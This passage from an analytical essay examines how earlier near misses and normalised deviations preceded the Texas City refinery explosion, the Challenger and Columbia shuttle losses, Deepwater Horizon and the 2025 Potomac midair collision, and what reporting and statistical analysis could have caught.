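The advisory would probably not have changed how the crew interpreted the pressure test, because it did not explain what a reading of 1,400 psi meant. If the crew had heard how their North Sea colleagues explained away the data, they might have been more suspicious of the "bladder effect", but the men who proposed it were experienced and said they had seen it before.

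The advisory had a better chance of helping during the next hour and forty minutes. As on Sedco 711, the crew trusted a tested barrier, arranged the tanks in a way that hid the inflow and did not recognise the signs. Hindsight bias is not much of a problem either, because Transocean had written the lesson down before the blowout. Transocean had time to send the advisory, and one forwarded email would have been enough. If the crew had calculated the volumes as it required, they could have seen that too much fluid was coming back. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill concluded that closing the blowout preventer before gas entered the riser should have stopped the flow, and that the crew still had time to do this when they noticed the odd pressures at 9.30.

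It is much less certain that the crew would have followed the advisory. They had received a reminder to watch the well a month earlier, after a kick of their own, but its effect wore off. The commission's lawyers thought the crew would probably have dismissed even a direct warning about the cement once they believed the test had succeeded. Reading the advisory might have prevented the blowout, but a rehearsed procedure that kept the returning fluid in measured pits would have been a stronger safeguard.

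After Sedco 711, Shell also proposed to agree with Transocean which decisions needed support from managers or engineers on shore. Such a rule might have helped with the test. BP had no clear one, and its supervisors apparently did not ask anyone on shore to help interpret the result. Several of BP's onshore managers and engineers later said they would have insisted on more testing. They had an interest in saying so, but an email exchange supports them. Less than a week after the blowout, Kaluza described the "bladder effect" in an email to colleagues. Pat O'Bryan, a senior BP manager who had been visiting the rig during the test, replied to a forwarded copy with several lines of question marks.

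## Repeated deviations at Texas City and in the space shuttle programme

On the Deepwater Horizon, Jason Anderson reportedly explained a dangerous pressure reading by saying that it happened all the time. Operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, could truthfully have said the same about overfilling one of their towers, which they did in most start-ups for five years. On 23 March 2005 the tower overflowed, and the explosion that followed killed 15 people and injured 180. NASA, the US space agency, had likewise seen rubber seals leak repeatedly before it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and foam fall repeatedly before it lost Columbia in 2003.

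Somebody had to explain the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, but when something happens dozens of times without harm, people stop asking for an explanation.

### How the Texas City tower overflowed

The tower, called the raffinate splitter, was 170 feet tall and separated a liquid used in petrol into a light part and a heavy part. Liquid entered near the middle, and a furnace heated what collected at the bottom. The light part rose as vapour and left through a pipe at the top. The heavy part flowed from the bottom through a valve to storage tanks. The start-up procedure called for about 6.5 feet of liquid. The level gauge that the control room relied on covered a 5-foot span within the bottom 9 feet, so operators could not tell how high the liquid was once it rose above that span.

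A pipe ran from the top of the tower down the outside to three relief valves. If the pressure at the valves passed about 40 psi, they opened into a drum with a tall stack that vented into the air. The drum and stack dated from the 1950s and had no flare to burn off the vapour. Together they could hold about 22,800 gallons, while the tower could hold 154,800.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) reconstructed the accident in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The night crew filled the tower to about 13 feet, past the top of the gauge. One high-level alarm sounded, but a second, set slightly higher, failed. The day crew resumed filling the tower just before 10 a.m. The valve to storage was closed, partly because of a misunderstanding about where the liquid should go, so for three hours liquid went in and none came out. The faulty gauge, by now far below the surface, showed a falling level.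 At 1.04 p.m. it indicated 7.9 feet when the liquid stood at 158 feet.

Ten minutes later, liquid spilled into the pipe at the top. Its weight raised the pressure at the relief valves from about 21 psi to 64 psi, and they opened for six minutes. Liquid filled the drum and shot out of the stack, and its vapour formed a cloud that an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All the dead were in or near contractors' trailers, the closest of which was 121 feet from the drum.

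### The earlier start-ups

The CSB examined computer records of 19 start-ups from April 2000 onwards, the last of which ended in the accident. The liquid rose above the range of the gauge in 15 of them, or 14 of the 18 before the accident, and stayed there for more than an hour in eight of the 19. In two start-ups after the beginning of 2003, the pressure rose so high that the relief valves probably opened. Level and pressure both stayed within their limits in only one of the 19.

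The operators overfilled the tower on purpose. The level swung widely during a start-up, and too low a level could damage the furnace, so they kept it high and controlled the outlet valve by hand. Over the 19 start-ups, the high-level alarm went off 65 times and the low-level alarm nine times. The operators understood the danger of too little liquid, but their training did not cover the danger of overfilling.

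BP did not investigate any of the 18 earlier start-ups or treat them as abnormal. Managers could have looked at the records, but engineers and supervisors said they had not known about the deviations. BP had a computer program meant to report when a unit went outside its limits, but nobody had activated the reporting feature, and in any case the program had no upper limit for the level in this tower. As with the near miss over La Guardia, the event did not meet the definition of something worth reporting.

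The liquid never rose as high in an earlier start-up as it did in March 2005, so those start-ups may have been a long way from disaster. The crews did not know how far, because their gauge stopped at 9 feet.

### Eight releases from the same stack

Between 1994 and 2004, the stack caught fire twice and released six clouds of flammable vapour at or near ground level.

| Date | What happened | Follow-up |
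|---|---|---|
| 12 February 1994 | Another tower filled with liquid and its relief valves opened | Safety investigation |
| 17 February 1994 | Relief valves on that tower leaked | Same safety investigation |
| 27 February 1994 | Relief valves on a third tower opened five or six times in four hours | Logged as one environmental release of two or three minutes |
| 8 May 1995 | An operator left a vent on the raffinate splitter open for over 20 hours | Environmental investigation, which blamed operator error |
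| 4 October 1998 | The stack caught fire in a storm | None |
| 16 January 1999 | Liquid overflowed from the drum into the sewer | None |
| 23 July 2000 | The stack caught fire and burned over five 12-hour shifts | None |
| 25 March 2004 | Relief valves opened after a power failure | Environmental report |

The CSB gives the number of investigated releases as zero in one chapter, three in another and two in an appendix. The case histories account for the figures of three and two, since two releases led to a safety investigation and a third led to an environmental one.

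The release of 12 February 1994 most closely resembled the later accident. Operators spent 24 hours trying to lower the level in a 115-foot tower while a faulty gauge stayed at 91 per cent, and the tower filled to the top. The investigators recommended nine actions, including reviews of whether the drum and stack were adequate. Nobody signed off those reviews as complete, and the refinery changed neither the drum nor the stack.

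In August 2004 liquid came out of a similar stack on a neighbouring unit, seven months before the much larger release. The investigators concentrated on operator error and a broken level switch, and did not question the size of the drum or the open stack.

The refinery's owners, first Amoco and from 1999 BP, considered flares several times. Amoco dropped a refinery-wide project in 1993 because it would have cost $400 million. In 2002, engineers planning a flare for the unit next door asked whether to make its pipe large enough for this unit too. The refinery manager told them to "bank the savings" of $150,000 from using a smaller pipe.

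Don Holmstrom, the CSB's lead investigator, said that a properly designed and sized drum and flare would have contained the liquid and burned off the vapour. The size matters because having a flare did not prevent a release at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. In July 1994 operators there overfilled a tower, and the pipe leaving the flare's drum failed and released the flammable liquid. British investigators then recommended a device that automatically cuts off the feed to a tower when the level gets too high. Such a device, with its own reliable gauge, would have stopped the Texas City accident earlier. The Texas City refinery had 11 years after overfilling its own tower in 1994 to install either safeguard, so there is a strong case that acting on that release would have prevented the explosion.

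### Normalisation of deviance and Challenger

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a deviation that has done no harm so far.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's two booster rockets. According to the design, hot gas should never have damaged the rings, but on several flights it eroded them or blew past them. Challenger launched on the unusually cold morning of 28 January 1986. Cold rubber is slower to seal a gap, and gas burned through a joint. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

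Vaughan argues that managers mostly followed the safety rules, although many people concluded that they had knowingly broken them under pressure to keep to the schedule. Each time engineers found a damaged ring, they analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and recorded this in a formal review. The accepted damage then became the standard for the next flight, so the standard could slip without anyone being reckless. Slightly worse damage looked like a small change from something already approved, even though it was a large departure from the original design.

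When gas eroded a ring by a third of its radius, NASA treated this as a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected that the design allowed no erosion, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong. Corcoran calls many of the earlier launches "secret" near misses, because the rings would have failed if the weather had been cold enough.

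Vaughan's account fits Texas City only in part. At NASA, the people responsible for safety examined the deviation and approved it repeatedly, whereas the operators at Texas City came to accept it among themselves and their managers did not examine it. BP first needed to analyse the deviation, while NASA already had an analysis that someone needed to challenge.

### Foam strikes and the loss of Columbia

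During the Challenger inquiry, the shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich, used foam as an example of how well NASA handled risk. The shuttle's large external fuel tank needed insulating foam to prevent ice from forming, but pieces of the foam broke off during launch and struck the shuttle. The specifications prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the vehicle. The tiles that protected the shuttle from the heat of re-entry were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them.

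On Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris damaged the shuttle's tiles, and NASA had to replace more than 300 of them. Engineers said afterwards that they would have found it hard to approve the launch if they had known this would happen. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) states that photographs showed foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images. Of the other 14, eight showed none and six were inconclusive. On average, a shuttle came back with 143 dents in its tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across.

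The worst damage of this kind came in December 1988 on mission STS-27R, the second flight after Challenger. Atlantis returned with more than 700 dents, about 300 of them over an inch, and one tile missing. The metal happened to be unusually thick where the tile had been. The debris came from the insulation on a booster rocket, so fixing the tank's foam would not have prevented the damage. But the flight showed that launch debris could nearly destroy a shuttle.

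In 1993 the engineers Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck published a risk analysis of the shuttle's tiles. They estimated the chance of losing a shuttle through tile failure at roughly 1 in 1,000 per flight, and found that about 15 per cent of the tiles accounted for about 85 per cent of the risk. The two main threats in their model were debris and poorly glued tiles. NASA therefore had a reason to take debris seriously before it caused an accident. However, the analysis covered only the tiles, and the foam that destroyed Columbia hit a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing.

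That foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of hand-shaped foam where the shuttle was attached to the tank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found six earlier losses from the same ramp:

- In June 1983 Challenger's tank lost a piece measuring 19 by 12 inches. NASA repaired the tiles and declared the problem resolved without recording any correction to the foam.
- In January 1990 engineers suspected that trapped gas was pushing the foam off, and made small holes to let it escape.
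- In June 1992 a piece of about 26 by 10 inches came off anyway and caused the largest area of tile damage so far. One NASA office called this an "accepted flight risk", while another said it was not a safety issue at all.
- In October 1992 and March 1994 smaller pieces came off, and nobody noticed until the board had NASA search old images after the accident.
- On 7 October 2002 a piece measuring 4 by 5 by 12 inches fell from Atlantis's tank and dented part of a booster rocket.

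Five of the seven foam losses, including the fatal one, happened on Columbia's missions. The board concluded that more losses were seen on Columbia because it had carried a suitable camera more often than most of the other shuttles, though at first it had thought this was a pattern that NASA should have spotted.

The loss of bipod foam in October 2002 was the best chance to prevent the accident. NASA's photography group recommended classifying it as an anomaly, which would have required someone to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. The managers refused, although they had classified every earlier bipod loss they knew about as an anomaly. Instead, they asked for a study of the cause by December, after the next mission. They later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's mission.

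Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. According to the board's findings as reproduced by Spaceflight Now, foam came off 81.7 seconds later and broke through the heat protection on the left wing. Another extract on the same site describes three requests by NASA staff for images of the wing in orbit, and at least eight missed opportunities that might have revealed the damage. On 1 February hot gas entered the wing during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died.

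If managers had classified the October foam loss as an anomaly and enforced their own rule, Columbia would not have launched with that ramp unless someone had persuaded them it was harmless. They had accepted such arguments before, so the classification alone might not have prevented the accident. Redesigning the bipod ramp would have prevented it, but foam from elsewhere on the tank would still have been a danger. After the accident, NASA removed the foam ramps and used heaters to prevent ice. On the next flight, in 2005, a large piece of foam came off a different part of the tank but missed the shuttle.

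### What a run of harmless events can prove

Suppose that every flight with foam loss has the same chance, p, of ending in disaster, and that the flights are independent. The chance that n of them all end safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After n harmless events, if n is large, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the accident rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 harmless events, for example, one can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the accident rate is below about 3 in 100.

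The 65 missions in the foam record appear to include Columbia's last, which leaves 64 harmless ones. The table gives exact solutions because the 3/n shortcut overestimates when n is small.

| Record before the accident | Harmless events | Upper limit on the accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flights with foam loss in photographs | 64 | 4.6 per cent |
| Losses from the left bipod ramp | 6 | 39 per cent |
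| Bipod losses NASA knew about | 4 | 53 per cent |
| Texas City start-ups above the gauge's range | 14 | 19 per cent |

These are upper limits, and the true rates may have been much lower. But when managers decided in late 2002 to keep flying, the known bipod losses alone could not rule out a 50% chance that the next one would be fatal. NASA would have needed about 3,000 harmless flights to show from experience alone that the risk was below 1 in 1,000, and it had flown 112 missions. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck could reach a figure that low only by using a model of how tiles fail.

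A long safe record is also likely even when the risk is serious. If foam loss destroyed one shuttle in 100, the chance of 64 safe flights in a row would still be 53 per cent. The record did make a risk of 1 in 10 very unlikely. But a spacecraft that kills its crew once in 500 flights would usually have had the same clean record by then as one that kills its crew once in 5,000.

The calculation also makes accepting the deviation look more reasonable than it was, because it assumes that each event tested the same danger. Launches in warm weather revealed little about how an O-ring would behave in the cold. The foam that fell in October 2002 hit a booster, so it did not test the strength of the wing. With fewer real tests, the upper limit should be higher.

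Engineers can learn more from near misses if they measure them instead of only counting the accidents that did not happen. NASA could have plotted the size of the foam and the depth of the damage, and BP could have plotted the height of the liquid. The board listed trend analysis among the signals missing before both shuttle accidents, according to Space.com's *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*.

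### How people judge a lucky escape

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether people draw false comfort from near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Their participants included business students, NASA staff and contractors. In one experiment, they read about a manager of an unmanned space mission who, short of time, skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw. Three groups received the same story with different endings:

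- The spacecraft worked without trouble.
- The flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in a favourable position.
- The flaw caused the same problem, and the spacecraft was lost because the sun was in an unfavourable position.

The manager made the same decision in all three stories, but participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission, and much lower after the loss. It's reasonable to learn from outcomes, and the lucky escape should have lowered the ratings because it proved that the flaw was real.

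In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated rover on Mars and chose whether to drive through a dust storm or wait. They were all told the same probability of damage. Those who also learned that earlier rovers had come through such storms unharmed were more willing to drive. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the near misses made the same probability feel less risky.

In 2012 Tinsley and Dillon, with Matthew Cronin, found that the effect depends on how people see the near miss. In their hurricane studies, people took fewer precautions when an earlier storm had spared them, but more when the description drew attention to how nearly it had caused harm. This is encouraging because an organisation can choose how to describe its near misses. NASA played down the danger of foam loss by listing it in its documents as a maintenance matter. The evidence is limited, however, because much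 of it comes from the same small group of researchers and from short scenarios. People who work with a hazard for years may respond differently.

### The reasons for accepting the deviations

The people who accepted these deviations had reasons beyond past luck. The O-ring engineers had tests suggesting that an eroded ring would still seal, and each joint had a second ring. NASA's engineers had examined the 1992 tile damage and found it shallow. Foam fell on most flights, so a rule against flying with any foam loss would have grounded the shuttle until NASA fixed the problem, which it still had not done after more than 20 years. The Texas City operators deviated to protect a furnace. The industry's guide to relief systems listed 16 causes of excess pressure but not an overfilled tower, and in 1994 the US workplace safety regulator had withdrawn a complaint about a similar stack at the refinery.

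Given hindsight bias, these reasons deserve weight, and some deviations are harmless. Engineers often find that a design requirement was stricter than necessary, and continuing to enforce it would be wasteful. Accepting a deviation should depend on whether they understand it well enough to know when it would stop being harmless.

NASA sensibly defined an accepted risk as a threat that was known and understood, and whose circumstances were unlikely to recur. The foam met neither condition. It kept falling, and the holes meant to fix the problem in 1990 had not done so. According to findings published by Spaceflight Now, engineers had no reliable way to inspect the foam on the tank for flaws, and the board found hidden defects when it had three bipod ramps cut open. By its own definition, NASA should not have accepted the risk, and it could have recognised this before Columbia was lost.

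## Close calls reported in aviation, 1974 and 2025

BP and NASA could have studied their own recorded deviations at any time, but an airline crew may need a lesson that only a rival company has learned. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending towards Dulles Airport, near Washington, in poor visibility. The crew misunderstood the approach instructions, went down too early and flew into a mountaintop, killing everyone on board.

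Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake in similar conditions and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to the National Academy of Engineering, the crew reported it to United's new internal reporting programme, and the company alerted all its own pilots. United had no established way to tell other airlines, so the TWA crew knew nothing about it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, learned of the United crew's near miss while examining the crash.

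Before the accident, United had noticed the near miss, analysed it and acted on it. The only step that failed was passing the lesson on to everyone at risk. Nobody can be sure that a warning would have saved Flight 514, but a pilot who knew that another crew had almost hit the same mountain would have had a specific reason to question the early descent.

### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

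In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to collect reports of close calls from the whole industry. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it to protect the people who report, since the FAA can penalise pilots.

Pilots send most of the reports, but air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and ground staff can also send them. The system does not accept reports of accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. If a pilot breaks a rule by mistake and reports it, the FAA may still take action, but it will not suspend the pilot's certificate to fly. The FAA's regulations also prohibit it from using the reports in enforcement.

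Tamuz found that this incentive affects what people write. Some pilots send only a few lines, apparently just to protect themselves. Others take the trouble to describe dangers even when they broke no rule and have nothing to gain by reporting.

The analysts, who are retired pilots and controllers, first pick out hazards that call for an immediate warning, then choose which of the remaining reports to examine in depth. They sometimes call the person who filed a report for more details, but they do not investigate the event independently. They combine reports of the same event, remove anything that identifies the people or airlines involved, and add the result to a public database. They also brief the FAA, issue alerts and publish a newsletter of instructive cases.

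Removing the airlines' names makes pilots from competing companies more willing to report, but it also prevents anyone from using the database to find a fault in one airline's procedures. Tamuz contrasts this with a programme at American Airlines, where managers, the pilots' union and FAA staff review reports together and can rewrite a confusing procedure or arrange for a pilot to retrain. However, a single airline sees fewer events, so it may mistake part of a national pattern for an isolated mishap.

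NASA's analysts identified the danger of the wake behind the Boeing 757 from scattered reports, as the reporting system's founders had intended. But the analysts cannot order changes, so their discovery did not prevent the accidents that followed. The fault lay in the prescribed distance between aircraft, which only the FAA could change, and nobody was obliged to make sure the warning reached the officials responsible.

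### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet, American Airlines flight 5342, collided over the Potomac River beside Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

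The helicopter was flying south on Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank with a maximum height of 200 feet. Aeroplanes landing on the airport's runway 33 cross the same bank. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), calculates that a helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would pass only about 75 feet below an aeroplane on the normal glide path. The gap would be smaller further out over the water.

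The jet had been heading for a different runway when the controller asked its crew to switch to runway 33. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter crew about the jet. They replied that they could see it and asked for visual separation, which makes the pilots responsible for keeping clear of the other aircraft by sight. He approved the request, but it was dark and the jet was one of five aeroplanes approaching from the south, so the crew could easily have been looking at another one.

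Twenty seconds before the collision, with an alarm sounding in the tower, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight and then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a transmit key, which blocked part of the instruction. The crew again said they could see the jet. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

The controller was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes, although the tower could have split the job between two people. In her testimony to Congress as NTSB chair, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) adds that visual separation had worked so often that the controller probably did not expect a conflict. Repeated success had likewise made the danger of foam on the shuttle harder to see.

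### Earlier warnings about Route 4

The helicopter routes resulted from a near miss in the 1980s, when controllers at the airport cleared an airliner and a helicopter to take off at about the same time on crossing paths. The airliner's captain braked and stopped about 130 feet from the river. The NTSB then recommended a chart of helicopter routes, and the FAA published the first edition in 1986. The chart made helicopters more predictable, but it placed one of their routes under the approach to runway 33.

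In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided at the site of the later accident, where that approach crosses Route 4. A working group of tower controllers proposed moving this part of the route east, over a motorway. One member recalled hearing that the route could not be removed for reasons of security or continuity of government. The NTSB found no record of the proposal or of any reply, so this account relies on interviews and testimony.

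In 2022 the group proposed a milder remedy. After reviewing close encounters picked out by an FAA computer system, it wanted the chart to mark three "hotspots" where pilots should take particular care, including the point where Route 4 crossed the runway 33 approach. The proposal also included changes to helicopter zones to reduce noise. The FAA's charting office made the noise changes but refused the hotspots because its specifications defined a hotspot as a place on the ground. Similarly, controllers had once failed to report the near miss over La Guardia because it did not fit a definition.

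Individual pilots had also reported the danger to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. One, landing on runway 33, wrote that a helicopter crew had confirmed seeing the aeroplane and then appeared to turn into its path. In April 2024, another pilot was approaching a different runway when they received a collision warning for a helicopter about 300 feet below. The controller had not mentioned the helicopter, and the pilot never saw it. The pilot suggested better separation between helicopters and arriving aircraft.

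A former quality control specialist at the tower told the NTSB that aircraft often came too close without anyone reporting it, and that managers discouraged reports because they made the tower look bad. She said she suffered retaliation for raising such problems. The tower's operations manager called its safety culture "robust".

### What the records contained

The FAA defines a near midair collision as an incident in which aircraft come within 500 feet of each other and could have collided, or in which a pilot reports a collision hazard. It had no standard definition for the wider group of "close proximity events". After the accident, the NTSB assembled counts from several sources, including ASIAS, a programme through which the FAA pools data with airlines and other organisations.

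| Source | Who had access | Period | Close events near the airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Public | 1988–2024 | 33 |
| FAA near midair collision database | Public | 1987–2021 | 30, with any type of aircraft |
| Pilots' reports to airline programmes | Airlines, ASIAS | 2020–2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | FAA, ASIAS | 2011–2023 | 26 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | FAA, ASIAS | 2013–2024 | 90 |
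| Army near-miss reports | Army | 2019–2025 | 0 |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | FAA, ASIAS | October 2021–December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | FAA, ASIAS | October 2021–December 2024 | 85 |
| Radar: within 500 feet, helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 | FAA | January 2018–February 2025 | 348 |

Many of the 15,214 events may have been routine, since a nautical mile is more than 6,000 feet and the radar data do not show whether the pilots were watching each other under visual separation. The 85 closest of these events are more worrying. They happened about twice a month, always while the airliner was arriving.

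Written reports captured only a small share of the close encounters. The FAA's database listed 30 near midair collisions around the airport over 34 years, while radar showed 348 encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes in about seven years. Not all of the 348 would have met the FAA's definition, which also requires a possibility of collision, but the gap is too large for that to account for it. Pilots cannot report a helicopter they never noticed, and those who had agreed to keep clear by sight may have thought nothing unusual had happened.

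### How thousands of records hid one crossing

Much of the FAA's monitoring relied on warnings from the collision avoidance equipment in airliners. This equipment first gives a traffic advisory, which warns pilots of a nearby aircraft, and then a resolution advisory, which tells them to climb or descend. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, resolution advisories stop below 900 feet on descent. A jet crosses Route 4 well below that height. ASIAS had used these advisories to identify some risk near two bridges further from the airport, but it could not use them to detect risk at the crossing. Traffic advisories continue at lower heights, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not save them for analysis.

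Averages hid the problem too. Aircraft near the airport received 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, which put it 114th out of 257 airports. Runway 33 handled only about 7 per cent of landings when aircraft were arriving from the south. Suppose that a landing there was three times as likely as a landing elsewhere to involve a close call. The average for all these landings, relative to the rate on the other runway, would be

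0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 3 = 1.14

Tripling the danger at the crossing would therefore raise the average by only 14 per cent. To find it, an analyst would have had to separate helicopters from other traffic and map the encounters. The FAA could do this with its radar data, and after the accident it produced such a map, which showed the collision site as one of several clusters. Before the accident, its national analyses combined all traffic, and staff did not routinely count radar encounters by location. Instead, its computer system sent individual encounters to a quality assurance team. In 2022 the FAA introduced a review process that staff could have used to look for patterns behind such encounters, but suspended it after three months to revise it.

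The people involved in a close call often did not know about it. The Army and civilian helicopter operators were not routinely told when their aircraft had triggered an airliner's collision warning. They also took no part in the FAA's programme for matching pilots' reports with controllers' reports. The Army did not analyse its Black Hawks' flight data for safety problems, though a review after the accident found that about half of the helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 had gone above the height limit at some point.

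Army pilots thought the route was safe, and their experience seemed to confirm it. One had flown it about 200 times and met traffic for runway 33 fewer than ten times. He believed that the jets passed a few hundred feet above him, but controllers had kept him safe by telling him to wait each time he got near the jets' path, a habit that no written procedure required.

### The FAA's account and the changes since

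A senior FAA air traffic official testified that the agency had not identified the airport as an outlier for collision risk in its analyses. He acknowledged that the agency had missed the dangers of such complex airspace in its monitoring, including the reliance on visual separation. The FAA's position has some support. The 85 closest events occurred over a period in which ASIAS counted 944,179 airline operations, or about one event per 11,000 operations. The airline, the pilots' union and the controllers' union had not identified a heightened risk of collision from their data either.

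The NTSB put the FAA first in its probable cause. It cited the placement of the route, the failure to review routes and available data regularly, the failure to act on recommendations, and overreliance on visual separation. It also found that the helicopter crew had not kept clear of the jet, that the tower team was overloaded, and that the Army had not made its pilots aware of altimeter errors. It listed the lack of effective data sharing as a contributing factor.

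The FAA restricted helicopters around the airport immediately after the accident and took the dangerous section of Route 4 off the chart on 14 March 2025. It later removed the rest of the route, adjusted other routes, and charted cautionary areas, which serve much the same purpose as the hotspots it had refused in 2023. By November 2025 it had audited helicopter charts nationwide and planned to finish updating them by 29 October 2026.

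In January 2026, the NTSB made 50 recommendations, including standard measures of how close aircraft come to each other and prompt notice to everyone involved in a close event. It also asked the FAA to consider letting collision avoidance equipment give instructions at lower heights, which reduced the risk of a collision by more than 90 per cent in simulations of the accident.

### Whether the warnings could have prevented the collision

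Moving Route 4 after the 2013 near miss would almost certainly have prevented this accident, because the helicopter would not have been under the jet's approach path. The near miss happened in the same way, the controllers had identified the danger in advance, and the FAA had more than eleven years to act. Hindsight bias only partly weakens this conclusion, since the controllers' later proposal named only three places and the collision happened at one of them. The hotspot markings would have been less effective because the crew already knew about a jet and thought they could see it, though a marking might have prompted them to stop and wait.

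If security flights needed the route, the FAA could have closed it only while aircraft were using runway 33 or taking off in the opposite direction, as the NTSB recommended six weeks after the collision. This would have made the controllers' habit of holding helicopters a rule, though it would have caused some delay.

The reporting system created after the TWA crash would have given United what it lacked in 1974, a way to share a clear lesson. In 2025 the FAA already had the controllers' proposals and the radar data. Collecting more reports would have helped much less than requiring a named official to search the data for clusters of close calls and answer each proposal in writing by a set date. The official might still have refused to move the route, but would have had to give a reason that the controllers could challenge.

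A formal review requirement can also fail. An FAA order already required officials to review every helicopter chart once a year, but the FAA could not produce a record of any annual review of the Washington chart. The NTSB concluded that such reviews would have been an opportunity to identify the risk at the crossing.

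## What the accidents have in common, and near misses that did prevent losses

Controllers at Washington's airport had identified the danger and proposed a remedy more than eleven years before the collision over the Potomac. In most of the other accidents, too, someone had already investigated the closest earlier event.

The table shows how strong the claim is that investigation would have prevented each loss, based on the four questions about mechanism, foresight, time and remedy. The claim is strong if every answer is yes, partial if any is doubtful, and weak if any is clearly no.

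| Accident | Closest earlier event | Similarity | Noticed | Analysed | Passed on | Acted on | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWA 514, 1974 | United crew's near miss, 1974 | High | Yes | Yes | Within United | Within United | Partial: the crew might still have misread the instructions |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Davis-Besse, 1977 | High | Yes | Yes | No | No | Strong: engineers had drafted the rule the crew needed |
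| Bhopal, 1984 | Water in MIC at Institute | Moderate | Yes | Yes | No | At Institute | Partial: nobody knows how the water got in |
| Challenger, 1986 | O-ring damage on earlier flights | High, but in warmer weather | Yes | Yes, wrongly | Yes | No | Partial: each review had approved the next flight |
| Columbia, 2003 | Foam loss, October 2002 | High, but the foam hit a booster | Yes | Postponed | Yes | No | Partial: managers had accepted foam loss before |
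| Texas City, 2005 | Overfilled tower, February 1994 | High | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Strong: there were 11 years to fit a known safeguard |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Sedco 711, 2009 | Moderate | Yes | Yes | In the North Sea | In the North Sea | Partial: the crew might have ignored the advice |
| Potomac collision, 2025 | Near collision at the same crossing, 2013 | High | Yes | Yes | Reportedly | No | Strong: moving the route would have removed the crossing |

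### Where the lessons stopped

Seven of the eight earlier events, all but the foam loss of October 2002, led to some kind of completed analysis, although NASA's analysis of the O-rings reached the wrong conclusion. In four cases (TWA 514, Three Mile Island, Bhopal and Deepwater Horizon), the lesson did not spread beyond one company, plant or region. In the other four, people who could have acted on the warning received it but did not act.

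The near misses that went uninvestigated were mainly small deviations that kept recurring. Nobody looked into the high liquid levels in the Texas City start-ups, and the FAA did not map the close encounters in its radar data.

In the strong cases, the remedies also depended little on what the people in danger knew or did. Moving a helicopter route, for example, protects a crew even if they never hear why it was moved. Three Mile Island is a partial exception because the remedy was an instruction, but the operators would have had far longer to recall it than the TWA crew.

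No row is graded weak, partly because the table uses the best-matching near miss for each accident. If Bhopal's row used the plant's own earlier leaks, it would be graded weak, because those leaks did not point to a runaway reaction. The "noticed" column also overstates how often near misses were noticed, because investigators cannot later find events that nobody recorded. Corcoran counts about half a dozen recorded precursors to the Concorde crash, which began when the aircraft ran over debris on the runway, and asks how often the aircraft had taken off past debris without anyone recording it.

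### Why accident histories cannot show how often a near miss predicts an accident

Researchers looked for these near misses because an accident had happened. Working backwards shows how many accidents had a near miss before them. An engineer who has just had a near miss needs to know how many near misses have an accident after them, which is a different number. Suppose that 10,000 plants run for ten years:

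| | Accident | No accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 8 | 792 | 800 |
| No near miss | 2 | 9,198 | 9,200 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Eight of the ten accidents followed a near miss, but only 8 of the 800 plants that had a near miss, or 1 per cent, had an accident. Predicting an accident after every near miss would therefore have been wrong 792 times. Near misses still help identify the plants at higher risk, because the accident rate at the other plants is about 0.02 per cent, some 46 times lower.

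Now suppose that near misses are much more common, and that 7,992 of the plants without an accident also had a near miss. Eight of the ten accidents still followed a near miss, but the accident rate is now 0.1 per cent both for plants with a near miss (8 in 8,000) and for plants without one (2 in 2,000). Knowing which plants had a near miss therefore doesn't help predict which will have an accident. A book of accident histories would contain the same evidence in either case, because it would cover only the ten accidents.

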